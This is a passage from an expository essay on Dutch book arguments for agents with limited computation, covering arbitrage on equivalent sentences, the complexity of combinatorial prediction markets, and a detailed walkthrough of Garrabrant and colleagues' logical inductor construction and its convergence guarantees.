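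Many Dutch books are easy to verify. In Doty's example, a trader buys A for $0.40 and B for $0.50, and sells "A and B" for $0.30 and "A or B" for $0.70. The shares bought always pay the same total as the shares sold, so the trader keeps the $0.10 difference. This works because the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B". Doty proves that every guaranteed profit of this kind corresponds to a law of probability like this one, though in general the law is an inequality.

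A bookie can convince the agent that two sentences are equivalent by proving it. But if NP and coNP differ, no proof system has a short proof of every such equivalence. Some agents could then examine all of the bookie's trades and still have no practical way to confirm that the trades together lose them money. It would be harsh to call these agents irrational for accepting the trades.

### Coherent prices from a hundred worlds

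Setting coherent prices can be much easier than checking prices that somebody else has set. Suppose an agent picks a hundred rows of a truth table at random and prices every sentence at the fraction of those rows in which it is true. These prices are coherent, so they allow no Dutch book, and equivalent sentences get the same price even if the agent never notices that they are equivalent. This method works even for sentences with 100 sentence letters, whose full truth tables nobody could complete.

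But this way of avoiding sure losses can lead the agent to make very bad bets. If a sentence is true in none of the hundred rows, the agent will sell any number of shares in it for nothing. The agent also needs rows that agree with what it already knows. If it knows that a complicated formula is true, it needs rows where that formula is true, and finding even one such row is the satisfiability problem.

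The method fails completely for arithmetic. A single world that is consistent with the axioms and assigns true or false to every sentence would be a coherent price list of ones and zeros, and the program D shows that no such list is computable.

### A bookie with two secret primes

The worst case matters more when an adversary chooses the sentences. MacFie reports that if an agent prices satisfiability claims with a polynomial-time program, then unless P = NP, a polynomial-time trader can make more than some fixed profit against these prices at infinitely many input lengths. So it may not help the agent that most sentences are easy.

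A bookie can also create a hard question whose answer he already knows. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with multiplication. It is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but harder to recover the two factors from the product, and the difference in difficulty grows rapidly as the numbers get longer. The paper describes a hypothetical contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the last digit of a factor of that number. Someone who made the number by multiplying two others can price the contract, but even a large investment bank can't.

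The bookie can turn this contract into a price gap by secretly choosing two large primes, one ending in 3 and the other in 7, and telling the agent only their product, N, which ends in 1. Let φ be "The rounded rate will be 3 or 7" and let ψ be "The rounded rate will be the last digit of a prime factor of N". Arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are equivalent.

The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the rate will be 3, and no chance that it will be 1, 7 or 9, so it prices φ at $0.30. Two primes whose product ends in 1 may both end in 1, both end in 9, or end in 3 and 7. If the bookie chose the primes at random, the last case has a probability of about one half, so the agent prices ψ at half the price of φ, or $0.15. The bookie buys ψ, sells φ, and makes 15 cents per pair whatever happens to unemployment.

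An ordinary computer can find and multiply the primes in seconds. The agent's prices are about as good as they could be without factoring N, so the bookie should choose an N too large to factor in practice. Factoring records have risen as methods and computers have improved, so a cautious bookie would use at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Even an N that large works only while nobody has a much faster way to factor. A large quantum computer would provide one, but Arora and colleagues set this aside because their main results don't depend on factoring.

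Afterwards the bookie can reveal the prime factors, and the agent can confirm within moments that the sentences are equivalent and that it was certain to lose. The bookie therefore has an advantage here only in finding the equivalence.

### When the search pays for itself

A bookie who didn't make the pair has to pay for the search. If *s* is the stake, meaning the number of pairs traded, *g* is the price gap and *c* is the cost of finding the equivalence, the bookie profits only if

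*s* × *g* > *c*.

With a half-spread of *h*, the gain per pair falls to *g* − 2*h*. The bookie must also pay for searches that find nothing. If one search in twenty finds an equivalence, the profit from that one has to cover the cost of all twenty.

Suppose computing time costs $1 an hour and the price gap is ten cents. A truth table with 40 letters costs about 31 cents, so trading four pairs covers the cost. With 100 letters, the table costs about $350 quadrillion, and no market could absorb enough trades to recover that. But a better program might find the same equivalence in a second, so the agent can't rely on the length of the table for protection. The agent can use a similar calculation to decide whether to check the equivalence itself.

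The stake is also limited, because the agent has only so much money and may restrict the size of its trades. This limit protects the agent from bookies who need an expensive search, but not from the bookie with the secret primes, who spends almost nothing on the search.

### Markets in combinations of events

An auctioneer who takes bets on logical formulas faces the bookie's problem on a larger scale. In the market that Fortnow and colleagues designed, people offer to buy or sell shares in any formula, and the auctioneer looks for a set of offers to accept without losing money in any world. Deciding whether such a set exists is coNP-complete if the auctioneer may accept part of an offer.

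To prove that the problem is this hard, they consider a single order to buy a formula for 50 cents. The auctioneer can accept it without risk exactly when the formula is a contradiction. Because nobody sensible would pay 50 cents for a contradiction, they also construct a pair of orders at 50 cents each. Each order is reasonable by itself, but both can pay out together only if the original formula can be true. If orders must be filled completely or not at all, the problem moves to a class thought to be harder than both NP and coNP, where even a correct guess is thought to be hard to check.

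In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), Chen, Fortnow and colleagues studied the opposite task of keeping prices coherent while people trade. They analysed Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which sets prices automatically. In its simplest form, the rule begins with equal weight on every world. When somebody buys shares in a sentence, the rule multiplies the weight of every world where that sentence is true by a factor that depends on the number of shares. The price of a sentence is the fraction of the total weight on worlds where it is true.

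These prices are always coherent, but computing them is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard"), meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. This is true even if traders may only bet on sentences of the form "X or Y", where X and Y are events or their negations. Suppose there are *N* events, and for each of *k* such sentences, a trader buys enough shares to multiply the weight of every world where the sentence is true by 2<sup>*N*</sup>. A world where all *k* sentences are true ends up with 2<sup>*kN*</sup> times its original weight, far more than any world where at least one is false. The number of worlds where all the sentences are true can then be calculated from the prices, and counting those worlds is known to be #P-hard.

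The agent with a hundred fixed rows avoids this difficulty because it never has to adjust its prices to other people's trades. The result also leaves open whether typical markets are as hard as the worst ones. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, guessed that typical markets are easier, and tested this on bets from Yahoo!'s market for the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The 64 teams played 63 games, which could turn out in 2<sup>63</sup> ways, or about nine quintillion.

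Their market maker lets prices become incoherent as people trade, and periodically moves them back to nearby coherent prices. For example, if Duke and Cornell both won their first four games, they would meet in the fifth round. At most one of them could therefore win five or more games, so coherent prices for "Duke wins at least five" and "Cornell wins at least five" can add up to at most $1. The program repeatedly uses an integer programming solver (software for optimisation problems with whole-number unknowns) to find one outcome that would help to correct the prices, which avoids examining every outcome.

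When Kroer and colleagues replayed the bets, this method made the market's forecasts more accurate than a faster method that enforces only some of the logical constraints. Excluding the first 16 games, forecasts of individual results improved by a median of 12.4% on a standard measure of accuracy. During those 16 games, the two methods performed about equally because the full corrections were still too slow to be practical. So a market with quintillions of outcomes can be manageable, though this one had a regular structure and its bets weren't designed to be difficult.

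### Hiding bad assets in plain sight

Arora and colleagues examined a seller who deliberately creates the difficulty. The seller owns many classes of assets, such as mortgages, and knows which classes are worthless. Buyers know roughly how many worthless classes to expect, but not which ones. The seller groups the assets into many financial products, each of which pays a fixed amount unless too many of its assets default.

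If the seller groups the assets at random, the bad ones spread out and do little harm. A dishonest seller can instead concentrate them in some of the products, just enough to make those products much more likely to fail. Everyone can see which assets are in which product, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of asset classes that might be the bad ones for suspicious concentration. A real buyer can't do this because there are far too many sets.

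The buyer's task amounts to finding a dense patch in a network, where a line joins a product to an asset class whenever the product contains an asset from that class. The dishonest seller has created a group of products and classes with unusually many lines between them. Finding the densest patch of a given size is NP-hard in the worst case, but the seller's trick needs a stronger assumption. According to the slides for Arora, Barak and colleagues' talk *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the problem must stay hard when the network is random apart from one planted patch. This assumption could be false even if P and NP differ.

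If it is true, a polynomial-time buyer can't reliably tell a tampered portfolio from an honest one, and will pay the same price for both. For some products, the buyer can lose more than the bad assets would have cost them in total without bundling. This is not a Dutch book, because the buyer loses only on average and might get lucky. The seller also has some ordinary inside information, whereas the bookie knows only that two sentences are equivalent. According to Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, some securities can be intractable to price even if nobody has inside information or is trying to cheat, which may favour whichever side has more computing power.

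A seller's reputation may discourage tampering, but buyers could have trouble proving it. In some versions of the model, buyers can't find the planted patch even after the assets have defaulted, so the seller can blame bad luck. Arora and colleagues therefore designed products whose payments are less sensitive to small concentrations of bad assets. Buyers could detect any tampering heavy enough to reduce these payments by much.

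## Dutch books restricted to polynomial-time traders

The classical argument lets the bookie use any equivalence, however long it would take to find. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the bookie with computer programs that run in polynomial time and trade with the agent every day, forever. The agent fails their test only if some program can increase its winnings without limit while risking a limited amount, so an agent can lose ten million dollars to a program and still pass. They call an agent a *logical inductor* if it passes, and they proved that a computer program can be one.

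### Daily prices and released theorems

Each day, the agent publishes a new list that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any one day, so the agent can write out its whole list. They picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

The spreadsheet separates what the agent has worked out from what it could work out. For example, the agent can tell whether a long sum of ones is even, but it has to count the ones first. Until it has counted them, its spreadsheet may contain any price for "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", and the traders trade against the prices in the spreadsheet.

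A separate program, the *deductive process*, releases theorems. By day *n* it has released finitely many, and it never withdraws any. In the standard example, it releases on day *n* every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. Another example would be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

A world is *open* on day *n* if it makes every theorem released so far true and follows the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Unlike Hacking's personally possible worlds, open worlds depend on the deductive process and not on the agent's own reasoning. A simple equation such as "1 + 1 = 2" counts as an atom, with no internal structure, so it is false in some open worlds until the deductive process releases something that settles it.

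φ and "not not φ" agree in every open world from the first day, as do any two sentences that a truth table would show to be equivalent, even if the table has a billion rows and nobody has filled it in. The open worlds only determine the score of each trade, while the time limit applies to the programs that have to find the trades.

### What a trader can do

A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if its running time on day *n* is at most some fixed polynomial in *n*. A trader limited to *n*² steps, for example, has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues note that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, which could use a stricter or looser limit.

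A trader's program can contain any finite number of facts, such as the prime factors of one large number, so the criterion allows the trader to know things the agent doesn't. But to profit from bets on a new number every day, the trader needs a fast method that works for all of them.

The trader's order is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at any given prices. The formula can combine today's prices, earlier days' prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and using a restricted form of division. The market then supplies the actual prices. If the resulting order is to buy 3 shares in φ at $0.40 each and sell 2 in ψ at $0.30 each, the trader pays 3 × $0.40 − 2 × $0.30 = $0.60.

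Buying *s* shares in a sentence at price *p* changes the trader's net worth by *s* × (*v* − *p*), where *v* is again 1 or 0, depending on the world. A negative *s* is a sale.

### A penny a day from a double negation

One of the traders in the 2016 paper compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price gap in dollars, so at prices of $0.50 and $0.60 it trades 0.1 shares of each. The results below are the trader's.

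| Trader's net result | φ is true | φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 0.1 share in φ for $0.05 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Sells 0.1 share in "not not φ" for $0.06 | −$0.04 | +$0.06 |
| Both trades together | +$0.01 | +$0.01 |

In general, if the prices are *p* and *q*, the trader gains

(*q* − *p*) × (*v* − *p*) − (*q* − *p*) × (*v* − *q*) = (*q* − *p*)²,

which is the square of the price gap. As in the ten-cent book, *v* cancels.

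If the gap stays at ten cents, the trader has $10 after 1,000 days and $100 after 10,000, and its winnings grow without limit. If the agent closes the gap for good on day 1,001, the trader's winnings stay at $10 and the agent has passed this particular test.

Suppose instead that the gap shrinks to 1/*n* dollars on day *n*. The trader then gains 1/*n*² dollars that day, so its total gain never exceeds $1.65. A second trader whose orders are *n* times as large would gain 1/*n* dollars on day *n*. Its total would pass $10 after about 12,000 days and keep growing without limit. The criterion therefore has to consider every efficiently computable trader, since prices that are safe against one trader may be exploitable by another.

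### The definition of exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues evaluate a trader by its net worth on every day, in every world not yet ruled out by that day. The trader *exploits* the agent's prices if these values are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. On day 99, some worlds where the sentence is false have not yet been ruled out, and in those the trader is down $49.50. The release on day 100 rules out these worlds, so the trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are worth $100 in every world that remains. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day. It exploits the prices because its gains grow without limit while it is never down more than $49.50.

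The lower limit on net worth excludes traders that profit by raising the stakes. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares at a low price and sell them at a higher one, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It makes money in each round, but before each sale it has roughly ten times as much at risk as in the round before. Its net worth has no lower limit, so it does not exploit the prices.

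A trader can exploit prices even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at $0.20 and 10 in ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", every open world makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the agent keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

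The criterion is stricter than a ban on sure losses in that a trader can exploit the agent's prices without gaining in every world. Suppose φ can be neither proved nor refuted, and the agent's price for it falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share once the price is below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. At every stage, φ is true in some open worlds, and in those worlds the value of the trader's shares grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices, although it might never get any money back.

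### Trading before the proof arrives

The φ and "not not φ" trader takes no risk, because the two sentences have the same truth value in every world that was ever open. Suppose instead that φ and ψ are equivalent relative to arithmetic, but the deductive process has not yet released anything connecting them. The agent prices φ at $0.50 and ψ at $0.60, and the trader again buys 0.1 share of φ and sells 0.1 share of ψ.

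| World | 0.1 share bought in φ | 0.1 share sold in ψ | Trader's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | +$0.05 | −$0.04 | +$0.01 |
| Only φ true | +$0.05 | +$0.06 | +$0.11 |
| Only ψ true | −$0.05 | −$0.04 | −$0.09 |
| Both false | −$0.05 | +$0.06 | +$0.01 |

The trader still makes a penny if the truth values agree, but it loses nine cents in the world where only ψ is true. If it repeats the trade every day, it is down $89.91 in that world on day 999. If a proof appears on day 1,000, it rules out the two worlds in which the sentences differ, and the trader is up $10 in every remaining world. Its possible losses were bounded only because a proof eventually appeared. If the deductive process never connects the two sentences, the possible losses grow without limit.

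If new pairs keep arriving, a trader's worst-case net worth can fall without limit even if every proof eventually appears. Suppose the agent prices a new pair at $0.50 and $0.60 each day, the trader trades each pair once, and the proof for the *n*th pair appears on day 4*n*. Each trade makes a penny once its proof appears, so by day 1,000 the trader has made $2.50 on the 250 pairs with proofs. But it could lose nine cents on each of the other 750, so in the worst open world it is down $65. By day 10,000 it is down $650.

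The trader can solve this by limiting its unsettled trades. Suppose it never has more than ten pairs open, so that it has at most 90 cents at risk. It trades the first ten pairs on days 1 to 10, then waits until day 40, when the tenth proof appears, before trading ten more. The second round ends on day 200 and the third on day 840, each earning another ten cents. The winnings grow slowly but have no upper limit, so this trader exploits prices that a trader who doesn't limit its open trades could not.

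Keeping track of unsettled trades also takes computing time. The deductive process may be very slow to run, and the trader can spend only a polynomial number of steps checking what it has released. Traders in the proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count a trade as unsettled until their own check confirms that it has settled. They may detect a proof long after its release, which delays their next trade but never makes them exceed their limit on unsettled trades. If no proof ever appears for a pair, that trade counts against the limit forever, so a trader limited to ten unsettled trades has to stop after ten such mistakes.

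A later proposal, *Market Logic I*, limits risk by requiring a trader that has sold *g* shares of something to keep at least *g* dollars on hand, in case the price rises to $1. This rule would hamper even the trader that compares φ with "not not φ". Each day it would earn only one cent but have to set aside ten cents for the share it sold, although its share in φ would always cover the payment. Starting with $9, it would run out of free cash after 100 days unless some of its shares settled first. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring all the trader's shares together in each world.

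### A sentence about its own price

A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this rule with a sentence χ that is true exactly when the agent prices it below 50 cents on day *n*. The same trick that let the program D refer to its own text makes χ possible.

Suppose a trader buys one share in χ if the price is below $0.50 and otherwise sells one. At a price of $0.49, χ is true, and the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. At a price of $0.50, χ is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader makes at least 50 cents at every price. If it could do this with a new sentence every day, no agent could pass the test.

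The number of shares in an order must therefore vary continuously with the prices. A trader may, for example, buy one share below $0.49, sell one above $0.51, and buy (0.50 − *p*) / 0.01 shares at a price *p* in between. That is a tenth of a share at $0.499 and none at $0.50, so an agent that sets the price at exactly $0.50 loses nothing.

A trader can switch from buying to selling over as narrow a price range as it likes, but the range can't be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with limited precision. The rule restricts traders little in ordinary cases. The order based on the price gap between φ and "not not φ" is already continuous, and a trader that wants to act only on gaps above five cents can increase its order gradually from zero as the gap grows from five cents to six. Where the paper sketches a proof using a trader that switches abruptly, the full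 proof uses a continuous trader that makes nearly the same trades.

### Finding prices that defeat one trader

Continuity also makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. The construction begins with a routine called the *market maker*, which takes one trader's order for the day and finds prices at which that order earns almost no profit.

This is easy when there is only one sentence to price. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005 for making forecasts that correct the forecaster's past errors. The search used in that method also works here. Let *S*(*p*) be the number of shares the trader would buy at price *p*.

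- If the trader doesn't sell at $1, set the price at $1. Any share it buys costs a dollar and pays at most a dollar.
- If it sells at $1 but doesn't buy at $0, set the price at $0. Any share it sells brings in nothing.
- If it buys at $0 and sells at $1, then *S*(*p*) passes through zero somewhere in between. Set the price there, and the trader does nothing.

In the last case, the market maker can find the price by repeatedly halving the range, and seven halvings are enough to get within a cent of it. In every case, the trader's gain, *S*(*p*) × (*v* − *p*), is never positive.

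With several sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the market maker can't set the prices one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that any continuous function from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Their function takes a list of prices, adds to each the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If this leaves a price unchanged, the trader is either not trading that sentence, buying it at $1, or selling it at $0, and it can't profit in any of these cases.

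For the trader that compares φ with "not not φ", the rule swaps the two prices. When φ is at $0.50 and "not not φ" is at $0.60, the trader buys 0.1 share in φ and sells 0.1 share in "not not φ", so the rule raises φ to $0.60 and lowers "not not φ" to $0.50. The rule leaves the prices unchanged only when they are equal, and these equal prices form the diagonal of the square in de Finetti's theorem.

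The market maker never checks whether the sentences are equivalent. It would also set equal prices for two unrelated sentences if a trader compared them in the same way. All the logical knowledge in the construction comes from the traders, and the market maker only has to avoid losing to them.

The exact fixed point might include irrational prices, so the market maker tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the order gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. The limit must hold for every way of assigning true and false to the sentences in the order, including illogical ones. There are finitely many assignments to check, and the search always succeeds because prices close enough to a fixed point allow only a tiny gain. The trader can make at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third, and so on, which is less than $1 in total.

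### Why one trader is not enough

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) considers a market simpler than a logical inductor's, in which every price movement has the same size. It shows that anyone who knows a trader's code can compute a series of prices on which that trader never makes money. But another trader may profit from the same prices, and defeating that one takes a different series. Defeating traders one at a time is therefore not enough for a logical inductor, which needs a single series of prices that works against all efficiently computable traders.

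Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine the traders into a single *trading firm* and have the market maker set prices against the firm. They first need a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so they pair every program with every polynomial and use the polynomial as a time limit. If the program hasn't written a valid order within the limit, it trades nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others.

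The firm can't simply add up all the orders. Suppose one trader makes a penny a day from the gap between φ and "not not φ", and another makes the opposite trades and loses a penny a day. Their orders cancel, so the firm trades neither sentence. The market maker could then leave the prices at $0.50 and $0.60 forever, and the first trader would exploit them.

### Budgets

Another routine, the *budgeter*, caps each trader's possible losses at a fixed sum. With a budget of $1, the trader that loses a penny a day is out of the market after 100 days, and its orders no longer cancel those of the winning trader.

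Before each trade, the budgeter computes the trader's net worth in every open world. If the day's order could lose more than the trader has left in any of those worlds, the budgeter scales down the whole order so that it can't. The scaled order still varies continuously with the prices, as the market maker requires. If the original trader would already have used up its budget in some world open on an earlier day, the budgeter blocks all further trades.

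A small budget can permanently stop a good trader. The earlier trader, which repeats its trade in φ and ψ every day while waiting for a proof of their equivalence, could lose another nine cents each day. With a budget of $1, it could be down 99 cents after 11 days, so on day 12 the budgeter cuts its order to one ninth. From day 13 it can't trade at all, even after a proof arrives on day 20.

The firm therefore runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. If the proof appears on day 1,000, the copy with $90 never reaches its limit, because the trader is never down more than $89.91. By definition, any trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough never to interfere with it.

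### The weighted sum

The firm scales down each copy's trades to limit its total loss. The copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 2<sup>−(*k* + *b*)</sup>, so trader 1 has a weight of one quarter with $1 and one eighth with $2. The weights add up to 1. If every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose the sum of each budget times its weight, which is $2.

Suppose one copy's winnings have no upper limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of them, and all the other copies together can cost it at most $2, so the firm's winnings have no upper limit either. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, the firm does too. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) adapts the definition of exploitation to sentences that no observation could settle, and it uses the same reasoning. Each agent in its market can spend only what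 it has been allotted, so the others' losses cannot cancel one agent's unlimited gains.

Although the list of copies is infinite, the firm can calculate each day's order in finite time. On day *n* it runs only the first *n* traders and calculates a budget too large for any of them to have exhausted by then. All of a trader's copies with budgets at least that large place the same order, so the firm adds their weights together.

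The copy with a $90 budget has a weight of at most 2<sup>−91</sup>, so if it makes a penny a day, it would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> days to earn the firm one dollar. A trader that waits for the proof before trading can trade on a budget of $1, so its weight can be far larger if it is near the start of the list.

### Why no trader exploits the result

The complete algorithm repeats two steps on each day *n*. The trading firm writes its order as a formula that depends on the day's prices. The market maker then finds prices at which this order gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, and the agent uses these prices for the day.

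The firm's total winnings are therefore always less than $1. If some efficiently computable trader exploited the prices, the firm's winnings would have no upper limit. So no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and the agent is a logical inductor. The proof works for any deductive process that a computer can run.

The same argument limits what each copy of a trader can win. The firm makes less than $1 and the other copies cost it at most $2, so one copy's share of the firm's winnings is less than $3. Before weighting, the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* therefore wins less than 3 × 2<sup>*k* + *b*</sup> dollars. If *k* and *b* add up to 10, the limit is $3,072. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, it is more than 10<sup>30</sup> dollars. Every trader has a limit, but the agent can lose a great deal before the trader reaches it.

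### The five steps compared

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. The criterion changes each step of the classical argument about equivalent sentences.

| Step | Classical argument | Version with polynomial-time traders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment | The agent buys or sells at its prices, as the bookie chooses | The agent does so every day, for orders that vary continuously with its prices |
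| 2. Combination | The values of separate bets add up | The results of all trades on all days add up |
| 3. Loss | A price gap loses money in every logically possible case | A trader wins without limit and risks a limited amount, judged by the worlds open each day |
| 4. Irrationality | It is irrational to be open to a sure loss | It is irrational to be open to exploitation by an efficiently computable trader |
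| 5. Conclusion | Equivalent sentences have equal prices | No efficiently computable trader can exploit the gaps between equivalent sentences |

The agent is more constrained than before in that it can't quote a spread, refuse a suspicious offer, or stop after a run of losses. In compensation, the market maker has the trading firm's whole formula before it sets any price, whereas the classical bookie sees the agent's prices before deciding what to trade. The traders can still respond to the day's prices, because their formulas specify an order for every possible price list, but the market maker has already taken those responses into account.

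Schick's objection to adding up the values of bets is weaker here. A logical inductor posts new prices every day and may change them for any reason, including its earlier trades. Step 2 only adds up the trader's payments in each world, and doesn't require the agent to value a series of trades at the sum of their individual values.

Step 3 drops the requirements that the loss be certain and that it be a single loss. The agent can fall for the ten-cent book a million times and still be a logical inductor. The bookie with the secret primes can take 15 cents per pair without showing that the agent is irrational, as long as the winnings eventually stop. This suits an agent that has to learn logic over time, since it will make mistakes before it has seen enough proofs to correct them.

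Step 4 therefore needs a different defence. The classical version could argue that paying for nothing is foolish, but an agent whose price for an undecidable sentence falls towards zero may never pay anything, and may even keep the trader's dollar. However, it has accepted less than $1 in total for a promise that would cost it an unbounded amount in some worlds it can never rule out.

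## What agreement between equivalent sentences the polynomial-time criterion guarantees

A logical inductor may have a large price gap between two sentences that the theory proves equivalent for a very long time, but the gap shrinks to zero as the days pass. If a fast program writes a new pair of provably equivalent sentences every day, the gap between the sentences in each new pair on the day it is written also shrinks to zero, even if the proofs take far longer than a day to appear.

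### One pair, priced forever

Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that a logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept swinging from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below $0.40 and sell it above $0.60. The trader would gain at least $0.20 per swing and never risk more than $0.40, so it would exploit the prices, which the criterion rules out.

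The prices of provably equivalent sentences must converge to the same limit. If they settled at $0.50 and $0.60, a trader could wait until the deductive process had ruled out every world in which the two sentences differ, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other every day, making ten cents each time without risk. More generally, the limiting prices define a coherent probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory.

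This applies even to sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. For example, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice leave that axiom undecided, but they prove it equivalent to Zorn's lemma. The prices that a logical inductor working from those axioms assigns to the two statements approach a common value strictly between $0 and $1.

Agreement in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent could be right about every provable sentence in the limit by pricing every sentence at $0 and raising the price to $1 when it finds a proof. Such an agent never uses a proof of one sentence to adjust its price for another.

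### A new pair every day

Suppose an efficiently computable program writes a pair of sentences, φ<sub>*n*</sub> and ψ<sub>*n*</sub>, for each day *n*, and the theory proves the sentences in each pair equivalent. If P<sub>*n*</sub> stands for the agent's prices on day *n*, then

P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) − P<sub>*n*</sub>(ψ<sub>*n*</sub>) → 0 as *n* grows.

Only finitely many pairs have a gap of more than a cent on their own day, and the same is true for a tenth of a cent or any other amount.

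This follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *affine provability induction*. It concerns portfolios, which are combinations of cash, shares bought and shares sold. An efficient program describes one portfolio for each day, and the portfolios all stay below some fixed size. If each portfolio is worth exactly *b* dollars in every world consistent with the theory, then its price on its own day approaches *b*. (There are matching versions for "at least *b*" and "at most *b*".)

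For each pair of equivalent sentences, let the portfolio be one share bought in φ<sub>*n*</sub> and one share sold in ψ<sub>*n*</sub>. The portfolio never contains more than these two shares, and it is worth zero in every consistent world because the two payments cancel. Its price is the price of φ<sub>*n*</sub> minus the price of ψ<sub>*n*</sub>, so this difference approaches zero.

For example, a programmer might rewrite a slow program A as a new program B that always gives the same output. Let φ<sub>*n*</sub> be "A outputs 7 on input *n*" and ψ<sub>*n*</sub> be "B outputs 7 on input *n*". These sentences are quick to write. Each pair can be proved equivalent in arithmetic by running both programs on that input, though this might take 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The general claim that A and B always agree might not be provable in arithmetic. Still, the agent's gap on the *n*th pair on day *n*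 must approach zero as *n* grows, even if the deductive process confirms that equivalence only much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Equal prices can be inaccurate. If nobody can efficiently predict A's outputs, the agent may price both sentences at $0.10 when both are true. Another of the paper's theorems implies that prices should approach $0.10 if a tenth of the sentences are true and no efficient method can pick out a group with a different proportion of true sentences. If the digits of π really are hard to predict, that theorem also rules out permanently pricing remote digits as almost certain to be 9, which Hacking's axioms allow.

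The agent must also keep the gaps small on later days. The largest gap that the *n*th pair shows on day *n* or any later day approaches zero as *n* grows. It matters little that the theorem matches the *n*th pair with day *n*. A program that writes pair number *n*² on day *n* is still efficient, so the gap on that pair on day *n* must also approach zero as *n* grows.

### A trader that closes the gaps

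The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the fact that each pair's prices agree in the limit. If a pair's prices are far apart today, a trader can therefore buy the cheaper sentence, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closes. The trader profits from the change in prices and doesn't need to wait for a proof.

A simpler trader, adapted from one that Garrabrant and colleagues use for unpredictable sequences, does wait for proofs. Suppose the gap on the day's new pair exceeds ten cents on infinitely many days. The trader does the following each day.

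1. It writes down the day's pair.
2. It spends a limited number of steps checking which of its earlier trades the released theorems have settled. Let *u* be the number of shares it has bought in trades that it can't yet confirm as settled.
3. It buys 1 − *u* shares in the cheaper sentence and sells as many in the dearer one. If the gap is below ten cents, it scales the order down smoothly, reaching zero at five cents.

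This trader risks at most a dollar on unsettled trades, just as the earlier one kept at most ten pairs open, and it trades again as proofs appear. It earns at least five cents per share on every trade that settles, so its winnings grow without limit. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so the gap can exceed ten cents on only finitely many days. The same reasoning works for any other positive gap.

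### Incoherent prices on any given day

A logical inductor's prices can be incoherent every day. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct prices only finitely many sentences above zero each day, so when "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at nearly a dollar, the same sentence with enough double negations in front of it is priced at zero. A bookie who can write out the longer sentence can buy it, sell the shorter one, and make almost a dollar per pair. An efficiently computable trader can't keep doing this, because the inductor learns to price sentences of whatever length that trader can write.

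The criterion also places no restriction on prices over any finite stretch of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23.

The proof starts with a trader that exploits one of the two sets of prices and constructs a second trader that exploits the other. The second trader places the same orders the first would place on seeing the first set of prices. It can do this because its program can contain the finitely many prices that differ. After the last changed day, both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so from then on their winnings differ only by a fixed sum, and if the first trader's winnings grow without limit, so do the second's.

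An agent could therefore price φ at $0.50 and "not not φ" at $0.60 for its first trillion days and still be a logical inductor. The trader that makes a penny a day from this gap would collect $10 billion over that time.

### No computable deadline

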